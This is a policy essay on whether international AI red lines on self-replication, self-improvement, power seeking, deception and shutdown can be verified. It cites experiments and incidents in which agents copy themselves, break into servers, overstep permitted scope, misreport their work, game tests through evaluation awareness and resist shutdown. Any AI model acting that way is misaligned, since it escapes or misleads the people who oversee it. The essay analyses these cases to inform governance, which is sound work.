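An AI agent consists of the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training; a program that runs the model on suitable hardware; and scaffolding, the software that lets the model carry out commands on a computer. Copying the scaffolding alone is easy, but the copy is not independent. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that an agent built on OpenAI's o1 has to reach the model over the internet. A second copy of the agent would use the same OpenAI server, so the company could stop both by switching off that server. The paper therefore counts something as a replica only if it works like the original, keeps running and is separate from it.

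A system might also produce a successor without copying any files. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried several methods with small language models, including training a new model on samples of the parent's output. The small models could replicate and evolve in principle, but Hintze judged that this training method is currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically. The Beijing line covers creating a system of similar ability as well as an exact copy, so the method would count if it ever became practical, but an inspector who searched only for copied weights would miss it.

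The circumstances of the copying are just as important. A system may copy itself because someone told it to, as a backup program does. It may do so without instruction, for example because its operator is about to shut it down before it has finished its task. Or it may get onto other people's computers and keep running there while the owners try to remove it. Loss of control mainly means this last case, because switching off one machine would no longer stop the system.

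Published definitions of self-replication differ enough that the same experiment can cross the red line under one and count as routine computer administration under another. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, defines self-replication in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt to do so. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, working replica on other machines, made without human supervision. Pan and colleagues counted a copy that the model made on the same machine when instructed to.

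### The Fudan claim of December 2024

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that two AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, whose weights anyone can download, and gave each model scaffolding that could run commands on a server. Each agent started in a folder that held its own code and weights. It was told to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and nobody intervened until it reported that it had finished. The Llama system succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen system in 9 of 10, and neither refused in any trial.

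In three of its trials, the Llama system did not work out how to replicate. It sometimes left out the separate model that a working copy would need, or started a dummy server and treated that as the model. In another failed trial, an agent identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one running its own model.

The researchers also built two alarming scenarios. In one, they added code that detected a shutdown signal and prompted the agent to replicate before it was shut down, and a new copy survived. In the other, they told the agent to replicate and to pass the same instruction on to its copy, which it did. Both scenarios show that replication could help a system survive, but in each case a person had written the instruction to replicate.

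The main objection to the claim is that the trials show what the systems could do when told to, not what they would do unprompted. The researchers had also supplied the hardware, the files and permission to run commands, so the agents did not have to break into anything or hide from anyone. In some early runs the system copied itself from one computer to another, but both belonged to the laboratory.

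It is unclear whether the systems crossed the Beijing line as worded, because the line concerns copying without explicit human approval and assistance, and the researchers explicitly asked for the copying and provided the equipment. Pan and colleagues could reply that an agent able to carry out the steps after an instruction is also able to carry them out without one, so the approval may explain why the agent acted but not how it was able to. This is a good reply because the Beijing line limits what systems are able to do, but the reply gives little indication of how worried anyone should be.

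Ten trials are also a small sample. With 5 successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 19 to 81 per cent. This uncertainty would not matter if a single success counted as crossing the red line, but the Beijing signatories did not specify how reliably a system must succeed before it is "able" to copy itself.

Other developers had reported the opposite. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI and Google had tested the more capable o1 and Gemini 1.0 and given both the lowest risk level for self-replication. The Fudan team mostly followed the companies' methods, but it prompted its agents to plan three steps ahead and to note what was still missing before each action. The Fudan follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), explains that the team also tested the whole task at once, whereas earlier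 evaluators had tested parts of it. If better scaffolding can enable a weaker model to self-replicate, two honest laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the red line.

### RepliBench and the rise from 5 to 60 per cent

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides replication across the internet into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping access to them while avoiding human control. The institute's researchers tested the necessary skills separately, using 20 groups of tasks in closed environments with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors.

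In the first results, from 2025, the best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on 9 of them in their hardest variants. These scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeded in 7 per cent of independent attempts would score 52 per cent, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but too generous for one who would be exposed by the first failure. The models could rent computing power and handle cryptocurrency, but they never passed an identity check of the type banks use, and they struggled to steal well-protected weights or set up lasting copies.

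In the institute's later figures, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were still best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

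RepliBench is better at showing that a system has not crossed the line than that it has. If a model cannot perform a necessary task, it probably cannot replicate on its own. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the tests, or that it would try to without a prompt. Low scores can also mislead, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had not attempted. An inspector who saw only the scores might mistake a refusal for inability.

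### Replication across computers in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), researchers at Palisade Research report that three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models each broke into a vulnerable server and installed a complete working copy of itself, which then did the same to another server. They describe this as the first demonstration of its kind, since the agents in the Fudan experiments already had access to the target. The result removes one of the main objections to the Fudan claim.

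Another objection is that Palisade's researchers had made the target systems vulnerable on purpose. Outside experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, quotes the scientists' statement that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". That is a fair description of the ability, but it does not mean that a model has spread across the internet against its developers' wishes, or could survive there for long.

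The experiments also included a case that the Beijing line does not cover well. In some runs, Palisade's researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 install a Qwen model on the target computer, and Claude succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts. The Qwen model was not a copy of Claude and was probably less capable, so it may fall outside the line, which covers copies and systems "of similar or greater ability". The computer's owner would still have an unauthorised AI agent to remove.

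There is less evidence about AI agents copying themselves without being instructed to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two scenarios for testing how this might happen. In one, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. In the other, an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of the service to free up resources. Such tests come closer to the real danger than instructing an agent to copy itself, as Fudan did, but their results would be open to dispute, because an agent that starts a second copy of itself to serve more users may be doing what its operator wanted.

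### Why an announced crossing brought no response

No government is known to have treated the Fudan result as a violation. The simplest explanation is that none had promised to. The Beijing statement was nine months old and bound no state, and the registers and audits it proposed did not exist. Even if governments had signed it as a treaty, they would have had several reasons not to declare a violation.

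One explanation is that the evidence was contested, so no government could have been confident that others would join in. A government that accepted the Fudan result would have known that others could point to OpenAI's and Google's reassuring evaluations, and that they might not consider a copy made on instruction, on a laboratory's own computer, to be a violation. Publishing the paper made everyone aware of the claim, but it didn't show them how others judged it.

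It is also unclear whom governments would have penalised. One model came from an American company and the other from a Chinese one, so each government would have had to act against one of its own leading companies. A recall would have achieved little, because developers around the world had already downloaded the weights. Both models also ranked below the leading commercial systems, so a registration threshold covering only the most advanced models might have missed them.

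Perhaps the most important reason is that the researchers had only reported what two systems could do, and nothing visible had happened to anyone. This made it easy to move the line. In 2024 the alarming event was a copy on a laboratory computer, and by 2026 it was a copy on a computer that an agent had broken into. Next, critics may ask for a break-in against a well-defended network, and then for a copy that survives there for a month. Each request is sensible, but together they keep moving the line back with no clear place to stop.

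Governments could make the line easier to enforce by restricting conduct instead of ability. A narrower rule might prohibit any AI system from running on a computer whose owner has not agreed to host it. A single confirmed case would violate the rule, and nobody would have to decide what success rate amounts to an ability. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used a similar test in September 2026, when he said that AI which "escapes its testing environment" is too powerful. The drawback of such a rule is that many copies may exist by the time investigators confirm the first case, and Palisade's researchers point out that people would have to disable every one.

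### Why self-improvement has no obvious boundary

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building their successors. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the version that worries people as systems that improve themselves independently by writing their own code. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that models were approaching this capability, and argued for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow development of new frontier models.

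Companies will probably approach AI self-improvement gradually. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI tools first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. No step on this path is as clear as the difference between one running copy of a model and two. A person who uses a model to correct a line of training code has already let AI improve AI. At the other extreme, a laboratory might have no human researchers left. A red line would have to fall somewhere between these extremes, where each point is hard to distinguish from the ones next to it.

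Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. Humans supervised this work. Anthropic would have crossed a red line set at 25 per cent within six months, but nothing suggests that the activity is different in kind when Claude leads 26 per cent of the work rather than 24 per cent.

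In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

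Both claims rest on the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Anthropic's figure is a share of work and OpenAI's is a length of task, so comparing them doesn't show which company has automated more of its research. A company can change its share by dividing projects differently, or by naming a person as the leader of work that a model mostly does. A high figure may currently help a company by impressing investors, but if it led to a ban, the company would have a reason to report a low one. Today's voluntary figures are therefore a poor guide to how honest the reporting would be under a red line.

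### What AI researchers think of such a line

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

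They were nevertheless split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One participant, a forecaster, stated the central objection: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. If governments prohibited any model that scored above 80 per cent on a test of research skills, inspectors could check the score, but a company might build a model that did badly on the test and well in the laboratory. A model might also exceed the limit and be harmless. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the danger more accurately, but inspectors would not know what to measure.

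Governments can still use an imperfect proxy, as they do with the rule against chemical weapons. But what counts as a chemical weapon stays the same for decades. Research methods change so fast that a test that tracks the danger today may have little to do with it in two years. One participant, who works at a leading company, expected a threshold set in advance to look silly in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening.

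Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One called it "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Outsiders may also struggle to observe the work. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Timing was another worry, because a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

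Almost all participants favoured transparency, for example through mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Some presented this as an alternative to red lines, but governments would need the same reports to notice that a red line had been crossed, so transparency could equally be the first stage of a red line.

The study's arguments are more useful than its proportions, because only about 14 per cent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional contacts. The researchers used Claude to sort the transcripts into positions for and against. The interviews took place before the companies published their 2026 figures, which might have changed some minds in either direction. To its credit, the study reports a lot of scepticism even though one of its authors, David Krueger, strongly opposes unrestrained self-improvement.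 He told Fortune (2026) in July that it would be "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that is not clearly aligned, meaning one that does not reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

Evidence about Chinese views is limited, but it bears on whether rivals would recognise the same line. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there think an intelligence explosion, in which self-improvement becomes rapid and self-sustaining, is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mostly want to make money from applications. If these views are typical, Chinese officials might suspect that an American proposal to limit self-improvement has some other purpose.

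### "Without explicit human approval"

The Beijing line allows a system to improve itself if people explicitly approve and assist. A laboratory could therefore comply with the wording while an AI system proposes each experiment, writes the code and trains its own successor, as long as engineers explicitly approve every step and assist by providing the computers. It would comply even if none of the engineers could have designed the successor or could explain why it works.

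The approval may provide little oversight. If the system submits 2,000 changes a day to ten engineers, each engineer has 2.4 minutes per change in an eight-hour day. Competition would push the company to spend even less time on each. One participant in Field and colleagues' study predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process. They could do this without breaking the rule by having an engineer approve a month of experiments at once, because the signatories did not specify how much a single approval may cover.

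On a stricter reading, the line concerns what a system is *able* to do without approval. A regulator might ask whether the system could continue on its own if the company removed the approval step. If it could, it would have crossed the line, however carefully the engineers review its work. This reading comes closer to the danger, but it could prohibit a system solely because its operators might one day stop supervising it. Governments that host leading laboratories would have reason to prefer the lenient reading, and their rivals the strict one.

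The Global Call's example has the same weakness because it allows systems to improve themselves if they have "explicit human authorisation". It also applies only to systems that can "significantly" improve themselves, which is another matter of degree.

Requiring approval works much better for copying than for self-improvement. An engineer who authorises one new copy on a particular server knows what they are approving, and an auditor can compare the number of approvals with the number of copies running. An auditor can't count improvements this way, because one approved change may do nothing and the next may double the speed of research.

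### The call for a common threshold

On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect works on international AI governance, and the other two helped organise the Global Call. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) says that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It asks governments to use those limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent parties verify. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI.

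The statement does not define the threshold. It addresses two of the three tests, since a common threshold would help governments recognise the same line and independent verification would help them detect a crossing. But the quantity being limited grows continuously, so the threshold would mark only a difference in degree. Unlike an unconditional prohibition, the limit would also end once self-improvement is safe, and the statement does not specify who would decide that.

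A threshold of this type could still hold if everyone relied on one public measurement, as with the thermometer in Harvard Square. The most useful parts of the statement would help produce one. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings independently, and an authority with enforcement powers would oversee systems that companies use only internally. The auditors would also need to use the same method for every company and report to all governments at the same time.

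Governments could build a common threshold on the companies' own limits, which already exist and which the companies cannot easily call unreasonable. They would first have to freeze the wording and stop leaving it to the companies to judge whether they have crossed a limit. Companies can currently revise their limits. Anthropic loosened its safety policy earlier in 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026) in June. Companies may also be reluctant to declare that they have crossed a limit of their own. Several outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI may have crossed its own "critical" threshold in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

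Kaplan's argument is also the best case for a common threshold, since a limit on every company would remove the fear of falling behind, but it would have to bind both the United States and China. In the same week as the statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). More than 27 other heads of state and government had called for AI to remain under human control, a much broader aim than limiting self-improvement. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a more gradual approach. Countries would press companies to limit self-improvement now, and would invest in hardware verification that could support a later agreement between the United States and China.

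### Ratings

Independent auditors with access to internal systems could raise the checkability rating for self-improvement from weak to partial, but self-improvement would still lack a natural boundary. The ratings below also include the narrower rule on replication because it keeps the most salient part of the Beijing line.

| Line | Difference in kind | Mutual recognition | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
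| No system able to replicate without human approval and assistance | Partial: a running copy is a clear case, but ability depends on success rates, scaffolding and defences | Partial: uncontrolled spread would clearly count, but evaluators disagree about local copies and copies made on instruction | Partial: outsiders can test open-weight models, but need the developer's cooperation for others |
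| No system running on a computer whose owner has not agreed to host it | Strong: any confirmed case is a crossing | Partial: the central case is easy to recognise, but governments have not adopted the rule | Partial: investigators could prove a case, but probably only after the system had spread |
| No system able to improve itself without human approval and assistance | Weak: AI already contributes to AI research, and its share grows gradually | Weak: the approval clause has a lenient and a strict reading, and companies use different measures | Weak: the work happens inside companies, which measure it themselves |

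## Power seeking, deception and the ability to shut a system down

The Beijing signatories also wanted to rule out AI systems that take more power than they should or mislead the people who test them. It is harder for an investigator to judge whether a system has done either than to count its copies. The Global Call's termination principle would forbid anyone to build a system that nobody could shut down at once after losing control of it.

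### When an increase in power is undue

Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories defined neither power nor influence, but "unduly" is the hardest word to apply, because almost any useful agent gains some power. An agent that books travel needs a password and a payment card, and one that writes software may ask for a faster computer. Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in July 2025 that agents will seek more control to achieve the goals people give them, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. If he is right, agents will seek some power whatever their goal, and a red line has to specify how much is acceptable.

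Suppose a drug company asks an agent on Saturday morning to screen a library of molecules by Monday. The work needs 40 processor-days, so it would take five days on the 8 processors the company has given the agent. The agent works through a staff account, and an internal service gives any staff account more processors on request. The agent requests 32 more, records the request in its log and finishes in a day. It keeps the extra processors because nobody has told it to return them.

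One judge might see nothing undue in this, because the agent could not have met the deadline otherwise, the service approved the request under the company's own rules, and the log was accurate. An employee who did the same might be praised. Another judge might see a clear violation, because the company chose 8 processors and no person decided that the agent should have five times as many. The agent also kept the extra processors after finishing, so it ended the weekend with more power than the task required.

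Both judges are honest and have the facts right. The first compares what the agent took with what the task needed, and the second with what the company meant to allow. A regulator could choose one standard in advance, but under the first, an ambitious enough task would justify almost any acquisition, and under the second, an agent would have to stop and ask whenever it met an unforeseen obstacle. Under either standard, an outsider would need the agent's instructions, permissions and full log, and some idea of what the company tolerates from its own staff, nearly all of which the company holds.

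Observers disagreed about a much larger case in 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems between May and July. No human directed the individual steps. The panel, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, treats the episode as a warning about capable agents whose goals conflict with human intentions. Stuart Russell goes further in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, describing agents that "took control of a large part of OpenAI". Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls the agents' conduct "obedience, not rebellion", because they broke out only to do better at their assigned tasks. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls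 of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) blames poor restrictions and accuses commentators of accepting the industry's story about powerful agents.

The Beijing line limits actions, so the argument about obedience should not decide whether the agents crossed it. An agent that takes over a company's computers has increased its power, whether the takeover was an end in itself or a way to get a better score. The argument matters more for deciding who should be held responsible. But the incident also shows a weakness in judging an acquisition by what the task required. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. For those tasks, the test gives no point at which extra access becomes excessive. Social Europe reports that a minority of the agents declined to join the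 attack, describing it as unethical and outside their task.

### Written permission as a substitute for "unduly"

Negotiators could drop "unduly" and forbid agents to go beyond what their operators have authorised. A judge would then compare the agent's log with a list of permissions. OpenAI already tests for something similar, which it calls scope authorisation. Poor results on that test contributed to its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push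 through obstacles. The two judges in the drug company example disagree about the same trade-off, and OpenAI has not resolved it even though it can write whatever permissions it likes.

A written list makes some cases much clearer. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model in the series, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in some of them it explicitly told the model that anything not listed was out of bounds. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Two auditors with the log and the list would probably agree that this was a breach.

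The drawback is that the rule would cover trivial breaches as well as dangerous ones. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions more than 50 instances in which OpenAI's agents posted images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. These are real failures, but governments would not impose sanctions on a country over each of them, and people soon stop treating a rule as a red line if agents break it every week without consequences. An operator could also comply by authorising everything in advance.

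### Why deception spoils its own test

The Beijing line on deception prohibits any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. The signatories did not specify how often a system must mislead its testers to count as doing so "consistently". The word "cause" creates a less obvious problem, because designers can misunderstand a system's abilities without the system having deceived them. For example, a system may do badly on a test of replication because the testers gave it poor scaffolding. To distinguish this from deception, an outsider would have to know what the system could have done and why it did not do it.

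Someone usually knows when a ban is being broken. Officials who hide chemical weapons, for example, know where the weapons are, so inspectors can question them or search their files. But a deceptive AI system may have deceived its own designers, so an honest company could open all its records and still be unable to prove that its system complies.

Deception can make a test less reliable while raising its pass rate. Suppose inspectors examine 100 systems, 20 of which have a forbidden ability, and their test catches 90 per cent of those 20 and never fails a safe system. It passes 82 systems, of which 2, or about 2 per cent, are dangerous. Now suppose half of the dangerous systems recognise the test and do badly on purpose. The test passes 91 systems, of which 11, or about 12 per cent, are dangerous. If all 20 dangerous systems recognise it, every system passes and the inspectors learn nothing.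 A government that saw only the pass rate rise from 82 to 91 to 100 per cent would think AI was becoming safer.

A failed test is therefore still good evidence against a system, but a pass could come from a safe system or from a very deceptive one. The wording of the line adds to this problem, because the systems that most clearly cross it are those that nobody has caught. Once designers catch a system misleading them, they no longer misunderstand it, at least on that point, and its defenders can argue that it does not mislead anyone consistently.

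Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, and one training run does not show how other models develop. But inspectors cannot assume that a test that works early in training will work as well at the end.

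Awareness can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, because a model may be more willing to attack a target it infers is not real. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour might have reflected awareness that the exercises were simulated. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which seems right. But awareness can push the score in either direction, and an inspector cannot tell from the score which effect is larger.

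### From Beijing to Shanghai

Deception was the main subject when the IDAIS scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Their statement, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls the "Shanghai Consensus", says that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Russell as signatories, as well as Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Xudong Pan of Fudan University, who worked on the replication experiments. If the signatories were right, some systems had come close to crossing the Beijing line on deception within sixteen months of its publication, but they may not have crossed it, because a system can undermine safety efforts without consistently misleading a regulator.

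The Shanghai signatories asked for red lines on *actions*, which would change the Beijing line on deception from a limit on capability to a limit on conduct. Investigators could then cite a single occasion when a system gave a regulator false information about its abilities, without having to prove a general ability to deceive.

The scientists also recommended testing and monitoring before and after release, and research into systems that are safe by design. That research could matter most for deception, because a developer who could show from a system's construction that it is honest would not have to rely on its behaviour in tests. The mathematical proof the Beijing signatories mentioned would serve the same purpose, but nobody can currently provide one. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN panel warned that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions",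 as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. In the same report, the panel noted that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra proves

Tests can still catch deception, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. After finding this, OpenAI dropped the release it had planned for the following month.

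It is unclear whether the model crossed the Beijing line, which concerns misleading people about weapons, cyberattacks and the other listed dangers. The model misreported its work, which could be as minor as claiming to have checked a file it never opened. A model that misreports small things might also misreport large ones, but the tests as described do not establish that. Outsiders also depended on OpenAI at every stage, because the company ran the tests, decided what was good enough and chose to publish the result. If it had released the model instead, a foreign government would have had little basis for objecting.

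OpenAI intends to keep the same base model for later versions, look for the cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget. That may well work, but rewarding a model for doing well on honesty tests could produce either an honest model or one that is better at those tests.

Even a developer with full access may not understand what it finds. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the company said the behaviour "might be rooted in" training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, but that it was uncertain. The Beijing line requires designers and regulators to understand how likely a system is to cross the other lines. If OpenAI is unsure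 why its own agent behaved this way, a regulator in another country could hardly estimate that likelihood.

Governments could at least measure how well testers detect hidden abilities. One team would train a few systems to hide a particular ability, and a second team would try to pick them out from a larger group. Officials from rival countries could watch both teams and see how often the second one succeeded. This would give them a shared estimate of how far to trust a passing test result, although a commercial system might hide something in a way the first team had not thought of.

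### What a shutdown can demonstrate

A shutdown is easier to observe than honesty. Officials from two rival governments could stand in the same data centre, ask the operator to stop a system and watch it stop. Each would know that the other had seen it. This gives the termination principle an advantage over the Beijing lines on power seeking and deception.

The shutdown principle has changed as different groups have adopted it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines traces it in its FAQ to the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which oblige people to shut down any system if they can no longer ensure meaningful human control of it. The Global Call's example instead forbids developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" in that situation, so a developer would violate it by building one, even if control was never lost. The first IDAIS statement, from 2023, used termination as a penalty,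 which made every other red line depend on the ability to shut systems down. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that the scientists recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies, and asked governments to cooperate to preserve the ability to do this.

"Immediately" is the first term that is a matter of degree. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot, although the company had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It also notes that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. That response may be reasonably fast for people who had to work out what the alert meant, but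 a thousand agents each taking one action a minute would take 150,000 actions in two and a half hours.

A shutdown also depends on someone noticing the problem. Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped during the six days in between, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

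"Meaningful human control" also needs a definition, and the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offers one. It applies the term "loss of control" to cases where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. If the definition applies only when people have lost all three abilities, the termination principle requires them to stop a system that they cannot reliably stop. The principle makes sense only if losing one ability is enough. For example, operators might find that a system no longer follows their instructions but still be able to cut its power.

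### What one demonstration leaves unproved

A successful shutdown in one data centre proves little about the others. Suppose a system runs in 20 data centres and the shutdown at each has an independent 99 per cent chance of working. All 20 would succeed only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), yet inspectors who watched one site would almost certainly see a success. A single surviving copy might be harmless unless it could replicate.

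Inspectors could check every site on a register, but the register would list only the copies that the company knows about and admits to, so stolen copies would be missing. Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot shut down the copies that other people run, so a strict reading of the principle would ban publishing the weights of a powerful system. Companies in the United States and China have published weights, and their governments might prefer a reading that exempts them.

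A system might also cooperate with a drill it recognised but resist a real shutdown. According to the UN panel's preliminary report, as quoted by The Citizen, AI systems in laboratories "have been shown to violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". Tests for deception are also weaker when a system can recognise them, but the problem is less serious for shutdown drills because no system can keep running on a computer without electricity. Inspectors would learn most from a drill in which staff cut the power instead of relying on the system to obey a command.

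A shutdown might fail because of the people in charge of it. Hinton has warned that agents could manipulate the humans who are supposed to turn them off. A more ordinary worry is that a company may willingly stop one site at three in the morning for visiting officials, but hesitate to stop every site on a working day, when hospitals and banks depend on the system. OpenAI showed some willingness to accept disruption when it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. But OpenAI chose that pause itself, so it does not establish that OpenAI or any other company would obey an outside order.

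A narrower rule would deal with several of these gaps. Inspectors could order a shutdown without warning, and the operator would have to stop every registered copy within, say, ten minutes. The ten-minute limit is arbitrary, but all the inspectors could measure it the same way. The rule would probably cover only commercial systems, because no government is likely to let a rival switch off its military systems for a drill, or to let the rival's inspectors learn how to do it.

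### Agreement on "human control"

Governments have endorsed something close to the termination principle in general terms. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control", the German broadcaster DW reported. Two months later, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN.

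The shared phrase "human control" may cover different ideas. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of Xi's speech, one commentator points to an essay that the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal had published a day earlier. The essay seemed to use the phrase in a wide sense that includes preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. In that sense, a perfectly obedient system that made most of an official's decisions could threaten human control, even if the official could switch it off at any time. Western safety researchers would mostly see that system as working as intended. The commentator also doubts that Xi's words show concern about alignment as those researchers understand it.

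The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was well placed to narrow the differences. The organisers of the Global Call had suggested that it publish a brief setting out the scientific consensus on clear and verifiable red lines. Its brief of September 2026 is more limited. It gives governments a common definition of loss of control and a common account of one incident, in which, according to co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it "came together in a real system". It also warns that stopping the agents in that incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but it made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

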